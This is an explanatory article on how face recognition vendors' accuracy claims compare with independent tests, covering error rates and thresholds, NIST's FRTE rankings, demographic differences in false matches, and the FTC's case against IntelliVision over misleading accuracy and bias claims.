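# Vendor claims about AI accuracy compared with independent test results

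## What an accuracy figure means and how it can be checked

Companies that sell artificial intelligence systems usually publish figures on how well they perform. Face recognition vendors advertise the share of searches their software gets right, and makers of AI-text detectors advertise the share of passages their programs correctly identify as written by a person or a language model. Publishers of legal research tools have promised answers free of invented citations. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, release benchmark scores and safety results with each new model. Many of these figures are self-reported, meaning that the company that makes or sells the system also measured its performance. In an independent test, an organization outside that company designs the test, runs it and reports the results.

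Police forces, courts and universities buy these systems partly because of their advertised accuracy, and US law requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim when they make it. Outside testers have confirmed the company's figure for some products and found much worse results for others. When the two figures differ, both may be correct, because "accuracy" can refer to several different quantities, and the company and the tester may have measured different ones.

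Face recognition has a settled vocabulary for explaining and checking accuracy figures. The main reference is an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), and most of its ideas apply to text detectors and chatbots with little change.

### Two errors and a threshold

A face recognition program converts each face image into a set of numbers and compares two sets to produce a similarity score. In verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, the program checks whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. In identification, or one-to-many (1:N) search, it compares one image with a database of N people.

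In both tasks, the program can mistakenly match two different people or fail to match two photos of the same person. For verification, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the program accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. For identification, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody, and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is one minus TPIR.

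TPIR and FPIR describe different groups of people, so neither can be calculated from the other. Even specialists have made this mistake. The 2021 standard originally gave TPIR as one minus FPIR, which ISO/IEC corrected in September 2024. *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing as...* (Gerchick and Cagle, 2024), an American Civil Liberties Union essay about misleading test scores, contains the same error in a footnote.

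The system reports a match when the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote different figures for the same software, depending on the threshold and whether the figure counts misses or false matches. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, quantified this trade-off in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It ran Corsight's software on street video of 401 recruits walking through real crowds in London and Cardiff, and searched for them in a list of about 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised recruits on 93.8% of their passes when they were on the list, and wrongly flagged them on 1.2% when they were not. At a threshold of 63, it recognised 83.1% and flagged nobody wrongly.

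A threshold number is meaningful only within one product. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against reading a similarity score as a probability or a "percentage match", because every developer picks its own scale. Some scores run from 0 to 1, others up to 19,000. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to report a false non-match rate together with the false match rate at the same threshold. It also discourages single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common.

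Some searches use no threshold. Slides by Grother, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, show the same search with a reviewer looking through up to eight candidates and with a reviewer seeing only the one that scores above 3.0. Criminal investigators usually work from a candidate list, according to the National Academies, and the system returns that list whether or not the person is in the database. FPIR is then meaningless, because every search returns someone. TPIR rises, because the right person need only appear somewhere on the list, but an officer may still pick the wrong face from it, as Gerchick and Cagle note.

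*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the same software, NEC's NeoFace, on two kinds of images, with a different rule for reporting a match in each case. On still photos with no threshold, the software put the right person first in every search, a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100%. On live video at the default threshold of 0.6, TPIR was 89%.

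Database size matters too. If every comparison carries the same false match rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for an absent person returns somebody is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR while that product stays small. NIST (2022) gives a more general form in which FMR can differ between demographic groups. With an FMR of one in a million, FPIR is about 1% against 10,000 faces and about 63% against a million. Not every search algorithm behaves like this, and NIST points to one whose false positives do not grow in proportion to the database.

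### A watchlist search, worked through

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a police camera and that 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. The National Physical Laboratory notes that British police guidance suggests keeping the FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments, so this system is right at the limit.

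If a system checks 100,000 people and should flag 10 of them, a 99% detection rate gives about 10 right alerts, and a 0.1% false alert rate among the other 99,990 gives about 100 wrong ones. An officer who acts on an alert therefore has the right person about 9% of the time (9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.99)).

If a police system checks 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on its list, and handles all but about 100 people correctly, its overall accuracy is 99.9%. A system that never gave an alert would miss all 10 listed people but handle the other 99,990 correctly. Its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99%, even though it would be useless to the police.

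This result occurs because listed people are rare. If the same crowd included 1,000 of them, the same software would give 990 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones, so about 91% of alerts would be correct. A vendor cannot promise that percentage in advance because it depends on how many of the people walking past are listed.

Two facial recognition deployments can have the same false alert rate but very different results. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police reported the same rate for more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, but its cameras do find people.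 Its log of live operations, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 12 alerts, all correct, and seven arrests on one January day in Ilford.

Corsight's rates show how much the threshold alone can change the odds. The table applies them to the same imaginary crowd of 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist of 18,000 faces.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
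|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 9.4 | 120 | 7% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.2 | 53 | 15% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 18 | 34% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7 | 5 | 63% |

Moving from 45 to 60 removes about 115 wrong alerts and misses, on average, less than one additional listed person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the listed people are and what officers do to those they stop.

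### Stored images, staged trials and real use

ISO/IEC classifies biometric tests by what they evaluate. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images. Every algorithm is given the same data, so others can repeat the test, and the standard requires data that the developers have not seen. Some testers go further and use sequestered data, which developers never receive, so they cannot tune a system to the test.

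A scenario evaluation tests a whole system, including the camera, by having volunteers use it in a staged setting. The US Department of Homeland Security did this in 2022 with 575 volunteers, four camera systems and ten matching algorithms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that when people walked through in pairs, the best system identified 97.4% of them, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. About 97% of the errors came from the cameras and 3% from the algorithms, so a test on stored images would have missed almost all of them.

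An operational evaluation measures a system in actual use. It is the most realistic kind of evaluation but also the hardest to score, because the tester seldom knows the identity of everyone scanned. The Metropolitan Police log gives the watchlist size, the threshold, the number of true and false alerts, and an estimate of faces seen. It doesn't record how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected, since the police can hardly know this. A reader can therefore calculate a false alert rate from the log, but not a true positive identification rate (TPIR).

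To get around this, the National Physical Laboratory sent recruits through live police operations, logged each pass, and later ran the software on the recordings. This produced realistic video of people whose identities were known, but the test left out the officers who decide whether to act on an alert. Independent testers have published few operational results. Using data from 2023, the Bipartisan Policy Center found no independent body that ran operational tests across varied sites and published the results. It also noted that vendors and their customers often keep their own results private.

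### Degrees of independence

How independent a test is depends on who chose the data, who ran the test, who paid, and who could stop publication. A test is least independent when a company runs it on its own product with its own data and decides whether to publish the result. If the company uses a public benchmark instead, it no longer chooses the data, but it may have trained the product on that data, and it still decides which scores to release. If it hires a laboratory, the laboratory runs the test, but the contract may let the company block publication.

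NIST's tests of facial recognition algorithms are among the stronger checks on accuracy claims. In 2020 testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine said the agency uses images from government databases, charges developers nothing, and publishes the results for every algorithm it evaluates under the developer's name. But developers choose which algorithms to submit, and Romine cautioned that these are prototypes that may not exist as finished products.

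The Corsight test was independent of Corsight, but less clearly independent of the police, who would be the ones using the software. A national police body commissioned it, and the data came from the Metropolitan Police. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, on the police's own research site, Science & Technology in Policing, presents the test as independent. The earlier NEC study was even less independent of the police, because the Home Office funded it through the Metropolitan Police, which already used NeoFace. None of this suggests that the laboratory skewed its results, but it does mean that the customer chose which questions to ask.

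An independent test can also give a wrong result. ISO/IEC notes that even with stored images, where the tester should know who everybody is, data collection errors and overlaps between merged data sets can introduce errors into the identity labels. If one person's photos are in the test set under two names, the test counts a correct match between them as an error.

More often, the test is sound but fits the intended use poorly. In the Corsight evaluation, the recruits' watchlist photos were taken on the same day as the video. A real watchlist photo may be years old, and ISO/IEC calls for a time gap like the one in the target application, because faces change. The recruits were also told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The laboratory calculated the false-alert rates for an 18,000-face watchlist by measuring false alerts against ten times as many faces and dividing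 by ten, which does not hold for every algorithm. Gerchick and Cagle object more broadly that no laboratory has the particular photo database a local police force searches, or the full range of poor images that officers submit.

The small number of errors also makes these rates uncertain. Corsight's false alert rate at threshold 55 is based on seven alerts, set off by three people. Under an ISO/IEC rule of thumb, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. If there are no errors in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The recruits made roughly 4,000 passes, so the absence of false alerts at threshold 63 is compatible with a false alert rate of up to about 1 in 1,300 against the full list. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 401 people made all of those passes,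 which means the passes were not independent.

### Five questions for any claim

A vendor's percentage and a tester's percentage become comparable only once five questions have answers.

1. What exactly did the vendor claim? The wording matters, as do the date, the product version, and the error rate and threshold behind the number, if the vendor gave any.
2. What exactly did the tester do? This takes in the version tested, the data, the kind of test, and the four facts about independence.
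3. How large is the gap? Error rates show it better than accuracies do. A drop from 99.9% to 99% sounds slight and means ten times as many mistakes.
4. What caused it? The tester may have used harder images, a different threshold or an older version. Or the vendor may never have had evidence for the claim.
5. What did the vendor reply? Some vendors show that the tester used the wrong product or setting, while others fix the fault, reword the claim or stay silent.

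## How face recognition vendors quote NIST's rankings

Face recognition vendors often advertise their place in the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), NIST's continuing test of face recognition algorithms. NIST publishes the results, so buyers can check these claims. But NIST ranks the same algorithms many times, on different kinds of photographs and under different rules, so several companies can come first at the same time. Each vendor chooses which ranking to quote.

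Until 2023, NIST called its test the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), a name some vendors still use. It then split the test into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether a program can recognise a person, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) tests programs that analyse a picture, for instance by estimating someone's age.

### How the test works

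A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library and sends it to NIST, which runs it without seeing the code, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018). Developers may submit new verification algorithms every three months, according to Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part. In October 2026 NIST added a requirement that newcomers to the identification test first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026) in the trade publication Biometric Update.

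NIST runs every algorithm on the same images, which it withholds from developers. Most are portraits taken under well-controlled conditions, such as mugshots and visa application photos, but the collection also includes pictures from border lanes, self-service kiosks and webcams.

NIST runs six verification tests, which differ in the photos they compare. One compares two mugshots, and another compares mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. Three compare border photos with visa photos, kiosk photos or other border photos. The hardest uses faces turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that produces a fixed false match rate (FMR), by default one in a million, and reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold.

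For one-to-many searches, NIST writes the miss rate as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the database, R is the number of candidates a reviewer looks at, and T is the threshold. Each combination of N, R, T and image type can produce a different ranking. NIST calls a search without a threshold (T = 0) "investigation" and a search with one "identification". "Identification" is also the name of the whole one-to-many track, so a vendor that claims first place in "1:N Identification" may mean either kind of search.

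A vendor's figures can also depend on which edition of NIST's report it quotes. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports that NIST removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject from its mugshot collection. Miss rates fell for every algorithm, although no developer had changed their algorithm. A vendor that compared its figures from before and after the removal would have seen an improvement that came entirely from the change in test images.

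### How low the error rates are

In verification, more than a hundred algorithms now miss about 1% or less of same-person pairs when the false match rate is set at one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, on the results of March 2026, reports that Iris ID ranked 112th in the test that compares two border photos, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% at that setting. The article names QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, CloudWalk and Innovatrics as among the most accurate of more than 350 algorithms.

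The best identification algorithms already had very low miss rates in 2023. In February of that year, the French company IDEMIA correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a search of 12 million mugshots, a miss rate of 0.12%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a commentary on the March 2023 results, reports that the lowest miss rate of 0.12% came with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. At those rates, a million searches for people in the database would miss 1,200 of them, and a million searches for people not in it would return a false match 3,000 times. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* listed NEC of Japan among the leaders, with a miss rate of 0.15%.

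At this level the leaders are hard to tell apart. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that by August 2026 the gaps in the one-to-many results were narrowing and vendors were also competing on scalability and profile matching. The difference between miss rates of 0.12% and 0.15% can decide who ranks first, but it amounts to three more misses in every 10,000 searches, which few customers would notice.

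The fall in error rates over the past decade is much larger than the differences among today's leading algorithms. Grother, who presented NIST's findings in June 2026, illustrated the improvement with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One of these, from Cogent, gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would equal or exceed. An IDEMIA algorithm from 2024 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 both reported a strong match, with scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach.

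Grother also placed his own 2004 portrait in a database of 12 million people and searched for it with later, more difficult pictures. In the 2026 version, ten algorithms ranked his portrait first even when the search photo showed him in full profile. A test of one man's face can't measure accuracy across the population, but NIST's long series of results is consistent with it. Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error.

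These gains apply to particular versions of the software. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) recorded a twentyfold difference in misses between two NEC versions. A customer can therefore learn little from a company's current rank about a system bought several years ago. Grother calls the continued use of old algorithms a risk and advises buyers to write regular updates into their contracts.

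### How four companies came first at once

One edition of NIST's rankings can have several winners. In the February 2023 results, four companies each led at least one test, according to Biometric Update.

| Test | Leader |
|---|---|
| Mugshots, database of 12 million | IDEMIA |
| Mugshots, another database size | SenseTime |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | NEC |
| Webcam photos against mugshots | SenseTime |
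| Profile photos against mugshots | CloudWalk |
| Border photos against visa photos | CloudWalk |
| Kiosk photos against visa photos | CloudWalk |
| Border photos at least 10 years apart | CloudWalk |

Each of the four vendors could truthfully have advertised a first place in NIST's rankings. CloudWalk had the most first places, but a police force that searches frontal mugshots might reasonably have cared more about IDEMIA's.

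A vendor can also claim first place by leaving some rivals out of the ranking. CloudWalk and SenseTime, both Chinese, together led six of these eight tests, so excluding Chinese companies gives those six first places to other vendors. Biometric Update's *Trueface among western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores in NIST FRVT* reported in 2021 that Trueface had called itself the third-highest "western" firm in two categories. Western governments may have good reasons not to buy from Chinese suppliers, and a ranking without those suppliers would then be useful, but places in it depend on nationality as well as accuracy.

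Other vendors limit the comparison to algorithms that share a technical property. IDEMIA claimed to have the fairest of the 100 most accurate verification algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests*. This claim excludes any fairer algorithm that ranked below the top 100 for accuracy.

Broader phrases leave the reader to guess the rank. In 2023 Neurotechnology placed itself in the "top 4%" of 341 submissions from 93 providers, which covers roughly the first 14 places. Innovatrics described itself as in the "global top 10" after the July 2025 results and highlighted two tests, one with webcam images and one with visa and border photos. Paravision made the broadest claim. Its *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* links to the company's 2022 results under the headline "Most Accurate in the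 World", with no category given there.

### IDEMIA's and ROC's announcements

Vendors that do well in NIST's tests can word their claims very differently, as two press releases show. IDEMIA's public security division announced on 13 August 2026 that it was "#1 in most of the tested scenarios" of the one-to-many test. In September 2025 the Denver company ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, called itself the leading American-made supplier and the first Western vendor in several tests. The table shows what each claim covers.

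| Claim | Test and threshold | Rivals left out | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA: #1 in most scenarios | One-to-many; no threshold given | None stated | Strong earlier results; IDEMIA does not list the scenarios it lost |
| IDEMIA: #1 in all mugshot types | Databases of up to 12 million; no threshold given | None stated | It led the 12 million test in 2023; no error rate given |
| IDEMIA: #1 in visa-border, errors down over 40% | Visa and border photos; no threshold given | None stated | The drop is from its own 2025 algorithm; no starting rate given |
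| ROC: #1 Western in investigative search | 1.6 million people; top candidate only, no threshold | Non-Western vendors | A chart against Western vendors; no global rank given |
| ROC: #1 Western and #3 globally in verification | Visa-border and border-border; FMR of one in a million | None, since it gives the global rank | Consistent with its high places in March 2026 |
| ROC: #2 Western in identification | Includes profile photos; no threshold given | Non-Western vendors | ROC concedes that a Western rival was ahead |

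ROC's verification claim is the most informative of the six. ROC specifies the photos and the false match rate, and readers can see from the global rank that two non-Western vendors did better. ROC is less careful in the opening of its announcement, where it claims "top marks" in verification, identification and investigation, though further down it places itself second among Western vendors in identification. It also advertises the fastest search of any vendor, 1.45 seconds for a database of 12 million, which is useful to customers but is not a measure of accuracy.

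ROC's general standing has some outside support. Six months after the announcement, Biometric Update placed ROC's next algorithm fourth for pairs of mugshots and fifth for pairs of border photos. The algorithm's weakest result was 14th, on faces turned at least 45 degrees. Fifth place for border photos is consistent with ROC's earlier claim to be third, because other developers had submitted new algorithms in the meantime and a ranking of algorithms can differ from a ranking of vendors.

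IDEMIA's claim gives a buyer less information, although it sounds stronger because it has no regional qualifier. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) published no error rate, threshold or list of competitors. "Most" also implies that it did not lead everywhere. The claim is believable given IDEMIA's record. Besides its 2023 result, it was in the top ten on mugshot and visa photos in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*. The 40% improvement is harder to interpret without a starting point. For a border agency, a fall from 5% to 3% would mean 20 fewer misses in every thousand searches, while a fall from 0.5% to 0.3% would mean two fewer.

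In its announcement, IDEMIA told customers that its "top tier" fairness result means they can be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. A ranking cannot support that claim, because NIST does not test legal compliance. Grother lists certification and procurement among the things NIST's benchmarks do not provide, and NIST warns in its 2018 report that naming a product does not mean it is "necessarily the best available for the purpose".

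First-place rankings also go out of date quickly. About a month after IDEMIA's announcement, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). TrueSight had already done well in its first verification test. Claims that ROC is the leading American supplier, or that IDEMIA is first in most scenarios, should therefore include the date of the results.

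### Differences between groups

An overall error rate is an average over everyone in the test, and NIST has found large differences between groups of people. Its 2019 study covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Accuracy varied by demographic group for most of the algorithms. False matches were more common for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the very young and the old, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the algorithm.

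False match rates can differ far more between demographic groups than between any two leading vendors. Grother gives the example of an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023, with a single threshold meant to produce a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

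An average can still be low because two people picked at random usually differ in origin, sex or age, and such pairs rarely match. When the same algorithm compared young men from different regions of the world, many of the rates were around one in a million or lower. But a real impostor who borrows a passport will look for one that belongs to a person of the same sex and a similar age.

In a database search, the result also depends on who is in the database and who gets searched. Grother writes the expected number of false positives as

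false positives = pᵀ × FMR × g

where p lists how many people from each group the operator searches for, g lists how many from each group are in the database, and FMR is a table of false match rates for every pairing of groups. In his example the database holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within group A, 1 in 10 million within group B, and zero between the groups. A search for an absent member of group A then has an FPIR of about 20% (20,000 ÷ 100,000). For group B it is 0.8%.

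If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, it can expect 208 false positives, 200 of them from group A. The average false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 10.4%, but the rate is 20% for group A and 0.8% for group B. If the operator searches for 100 people from A and 1,900 from B, the average drops to about 1.8%, although each member of group A faces the same risk as before. A vendor may therefore have a low average only because few of the people searched for were from the worst-affected group.

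Good overall accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment. Grother cites a CloudWalk algorithm from December 2020, which was then the most accurate but still had very uneven false match rates. He also notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce the differences. He advises operators to measure false positives in their own systems, raise the threshold if necessary, and ask the developer for a fix.

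In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported that different vendors led different verification tests in September 2026 and that demographic disparities persisted. IDEMIA's "top tier" fairness claim is therefore worth checking. Grother's material includes two summary measures of demographic difference, and IDEMIA does not specify which one it used. Its claim also covers only false positives, although groups can differ in false negatives too.

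Age has a particularly strong effect on misses. NIST tested a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 on a database of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age. The algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had first been photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. It worked best on people aged 30 to 60, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. Finding missing children could therefore require a different product from identifying adult travellers, whatever the overall ranking.

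Some vendors do state such limits next to their headline figure. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for its Face ID phone lock, but says the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Twins are common enough for this exception to matter, since multiple births made up 3.2% of live births in the United States in 2022.

### Age estimation

NIST's age-estimation test has a similar difficulty. Websites and shops use age-estimation programs to judge whether a customer is old enough, without identifying them. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with demographics, image resolution, the age threshold and the weight given to each age group.

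The ranking of two programs that estimate age can depend on the mix of ages in the test set. In an invented example, program A is wrong by an average of one year for people under 25 and six years for everyone else, while program B is wrong by an average of three years at every age. If half the people in the test set are under 25, A's average error is 3.5 years and B ranks first with 3. If 70% are under 25, A's average error falls to 2.5 years and A ranks first.

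Even the relevant average error may be the wrong measure for a shop. Suppose the shop sells alcohol without an identity check only to customers the program judges to be 25 or older. It needs to know how often the program judges a 17-year-old to be at least 25. Such large mistakes are rare, and two programs with the same average error can differ greatly in how many they make.

### Portraits and street cameras

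The most common objection to vendors' use of NIST results is that scores on good portraits do not predict performance on street cameras. People at a passport counter stand still and face the lens, but people on a pavement may be looking down, half hidden or in shadow, and their faces may fill only a small part of the picture.

Grother, the NIST scientist, largely agrees. He says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of conditions including lighting, expression, resolution, blur and head angle. In his example of a well-posed portrait, the head can tilt sideways by 8 degrees but turn only 5 degrees in any other direction. Modern algorithms tolerate far more, as the search with his profile photo showed, but their error rates rise as conditions get worse.

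Grother shows that poor images can cause more false matches as well as more misses, although one would expect a blurred or distant face to produce low scores. In one example, an algorithm returned a high score when comparing an image of 32 by 24 pixels with a larger picture of a different person. In another, both the false match rate and the false non-match rate rose as faces turned away from the camera. A threshold that gives one false match in a million on portraits may therefore give many more on video.

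Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a watchlist of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alerts a day. If bad images raised the rate to 1 in 100,000, it would get about 50 with the same software and threshold. He also cites a real case, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He attributes false positives in live systems to two technical causes, low resolution and demographic differences. Demographic differences would make the effect of low resolution worse for some customers than for others.

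The US government's 2022 trial with volunteers supports the objection, because nearly all the errors came from the cameras, which FRTE does not test. NIST's ranking can still help a buyer rule out weak products, because algorithms that do badly on portraits are unlikely to do well in the street.

NIST has also begun a more difficult test, Face in Video 2024, which covers searches for people who are not cooperating with the camera. This is closer to police surveillance than a mugshot test is. For the main test, Grother says that a search will succeed every time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photo is no more than "X years" old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within acceptable limits. He gives no value for X, and he adds exceptions for twins, hidden faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences.

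## IntelliVision's claims and its own NIST results

IntelliVision Technologies, a company in San Jose, California, sells face recognition software that manufacturers build into their own products. Its parent company, Nice North America, put the software into the 2GIG Edge, a home security system, and the ELAN Intelligent Touch Panel, which controls smart home devices. Owners scan their faces to get access. Between late 2018 and early 2024, IntelliVision advertised the software as highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias, and said that a photo or video could not fool it. During those years the company also submitted algorithms to NIST, whose published results contradicted the claims about accuracy and bias.

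In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision of deceptive advertising, and the company settled. The table compares the claims listed in the FTC's *Complaint* with the agency's allegations.

| IntelliVision's claim | Where it appeared | What the FTC alleges | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Presentations to trade customers | Outside NIST's top 100 for false non-match rate on 19 December 2023 | Anyone, on NIST's website |
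| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Website | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | Anyone, on NIST's website |
| Trained on millions of faces | Website | Trained on about 100,000 people and altered copies of their images | Only someone with access to company records |
| A photo or video cannot fool it | Website | The company's tests were too weak for such an absolute claim | A buyer with a sample product |

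The accuracy claim compared IntelliVision with its competitors, so a ranking is a fair way to test it. But the ranking does not show how often the software failed, and the FTC gives no error rate. In 2026, Iris ID's algorithm ranked outside the top 100 and still missed only about 1% of same-person pairs. IntelliVision was a long way from the top, although fewer than 100 companies may have been ahead of it, because some developers have several algorithms on NIST's list.

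IntelliVision did better in some of NIST's other rankings. An algorithm it submitted to the one-to-many test in 2022 ranked 74th at matching border photos taken at least ten years apart and 95th at matching kiosk photos to visa photos, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. By citing only these rankings, the company could have advertised a place in the top 100, but not one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

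The claim may have begun with an older result. In March 2018 IntelliVision announced that it had scored over 93% on MegaFace, a public test of finding faces among a million others, and that this placed it second worldwide and first among commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision achieves 93% accuracy in Megaface face recognition challenge*. The FTC does not mention MegaFace in its complaint. If the ranking was right, the company had some grounds for its claim in 2018, but it kept making the claim as error rates across the industry fell sharply in the following years.

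IntelliVision may have been counting altered copies when it claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC says the company started with images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of them. Twenty variants of each person would make two million images. Developers often alter training images this way to help a program handle different angles and lighting, but this adds no new people, and a program needs many different faces to learn how people differ. IntelliVision also advertised "millions of images", which might have been true, but the FTC based its charge on the claim of millions of faces.

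### Who could have checked

IntelliVision was in the best position to compare its advertising with NIST's results, since it had chosen to submit algorithms for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The July 2019 edition of NIST's free public report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), lists one of them, intellivision-001, and charts its false match rates across age groups. NIST results for IntelliVision were therefore public for at least four and a half of the roughly five years in which the company made its claims.

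IntelliVision's owners and customers could also have checked its NIST results. Nortek Security & Control, which bought the company in May 2018, sold products under the ELAN and 2GIG brands and planned to put the software in its own panels. Other manufacturers heard the accuracy claim in sales presentations. There is no public sign that any of them objected. Some may have read NIST's tables and bought the software anyway, because it ran on ordinary cameras and small chips and a home panel doesn't need the most accurate algorithm.

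The trade press mostly repeated the anti-spoofing claim. When IntelliVision launched the feature in January 2019, Biometric Update's *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection* reported that the feature ensured the system would not recognise photos or videos of a known face, and gave no test result. The magazine SDM printed the same claim as fact, but Security Sales & Integration's *IntelliVision Adds Anti-Spoofing to Facial Recognition Analytics* attributed it to the company. In its launch material, carried by SecurityInfoWatch, IntelliVision also said that its video products ran in more than five million cameras and that its customers included Fortune 500 companies and the US government. A reader could easily have taken such customers as a sign that somebody had already checked the claim.

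NIST publishes test results but does not monitor how vendors advertise, so that was left to the FTC. The FTC announced its case about six years after the claims first appeared.

### What the law requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under FTC policy dating from 1984, an advertiser must have adequate evidence, called substantiation, for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy without having tested its product can therefore break the law even if a later test confirms the figure.

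The FTC used this rule for only some of IntelliVision's claims. It alleged that the claims about accuracy and training data were false or misleading. For the claims about bias and spoofing, it alleged that they were either false or unsubstantiated, which is easier to prove. It said the company's anti-spoofing tests were not sufficient to support an unqualified claim and had not examined whether the feature worked equally well for different demographic groups. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had fooled an IntelliVision system with a photo.

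The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025, after inviting public comments and receiving none. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect spoofing. The company may make claims on these subjects only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept.

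IntelliVision must also document the tests, including the number of images, the number of different people in them, and any technique it used to alter the images. It must keep evidence that contradicts its claims as well as evidence that supports them. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

The order leaves IntelliVision a lot of freedom. The company pays no fine for its past claims and can go on selling face recognition, whereas the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. IntelliVision may rely on its own tests and does not have to publish them, so a future customer could still see only a self-reported figure. The order doesn't specifically mention claims about the size of the training data, although the FTC could treat such a claim as an implied statement about accuracy.

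A consent order does not prove that the allegations were true. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied them, and no judge weighed the evidence. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a lower standard than proof. The order's formal findings cover only the company's identity and the agency's authority over it. Biometric Update therefore overstated the outcome when it wrote that the training claim was "found to be false". The accusations about accuracy and unequal error rates have stronger support because they rest on NIST's published measurements. The figure of 100,000 people comes only from the FTC.

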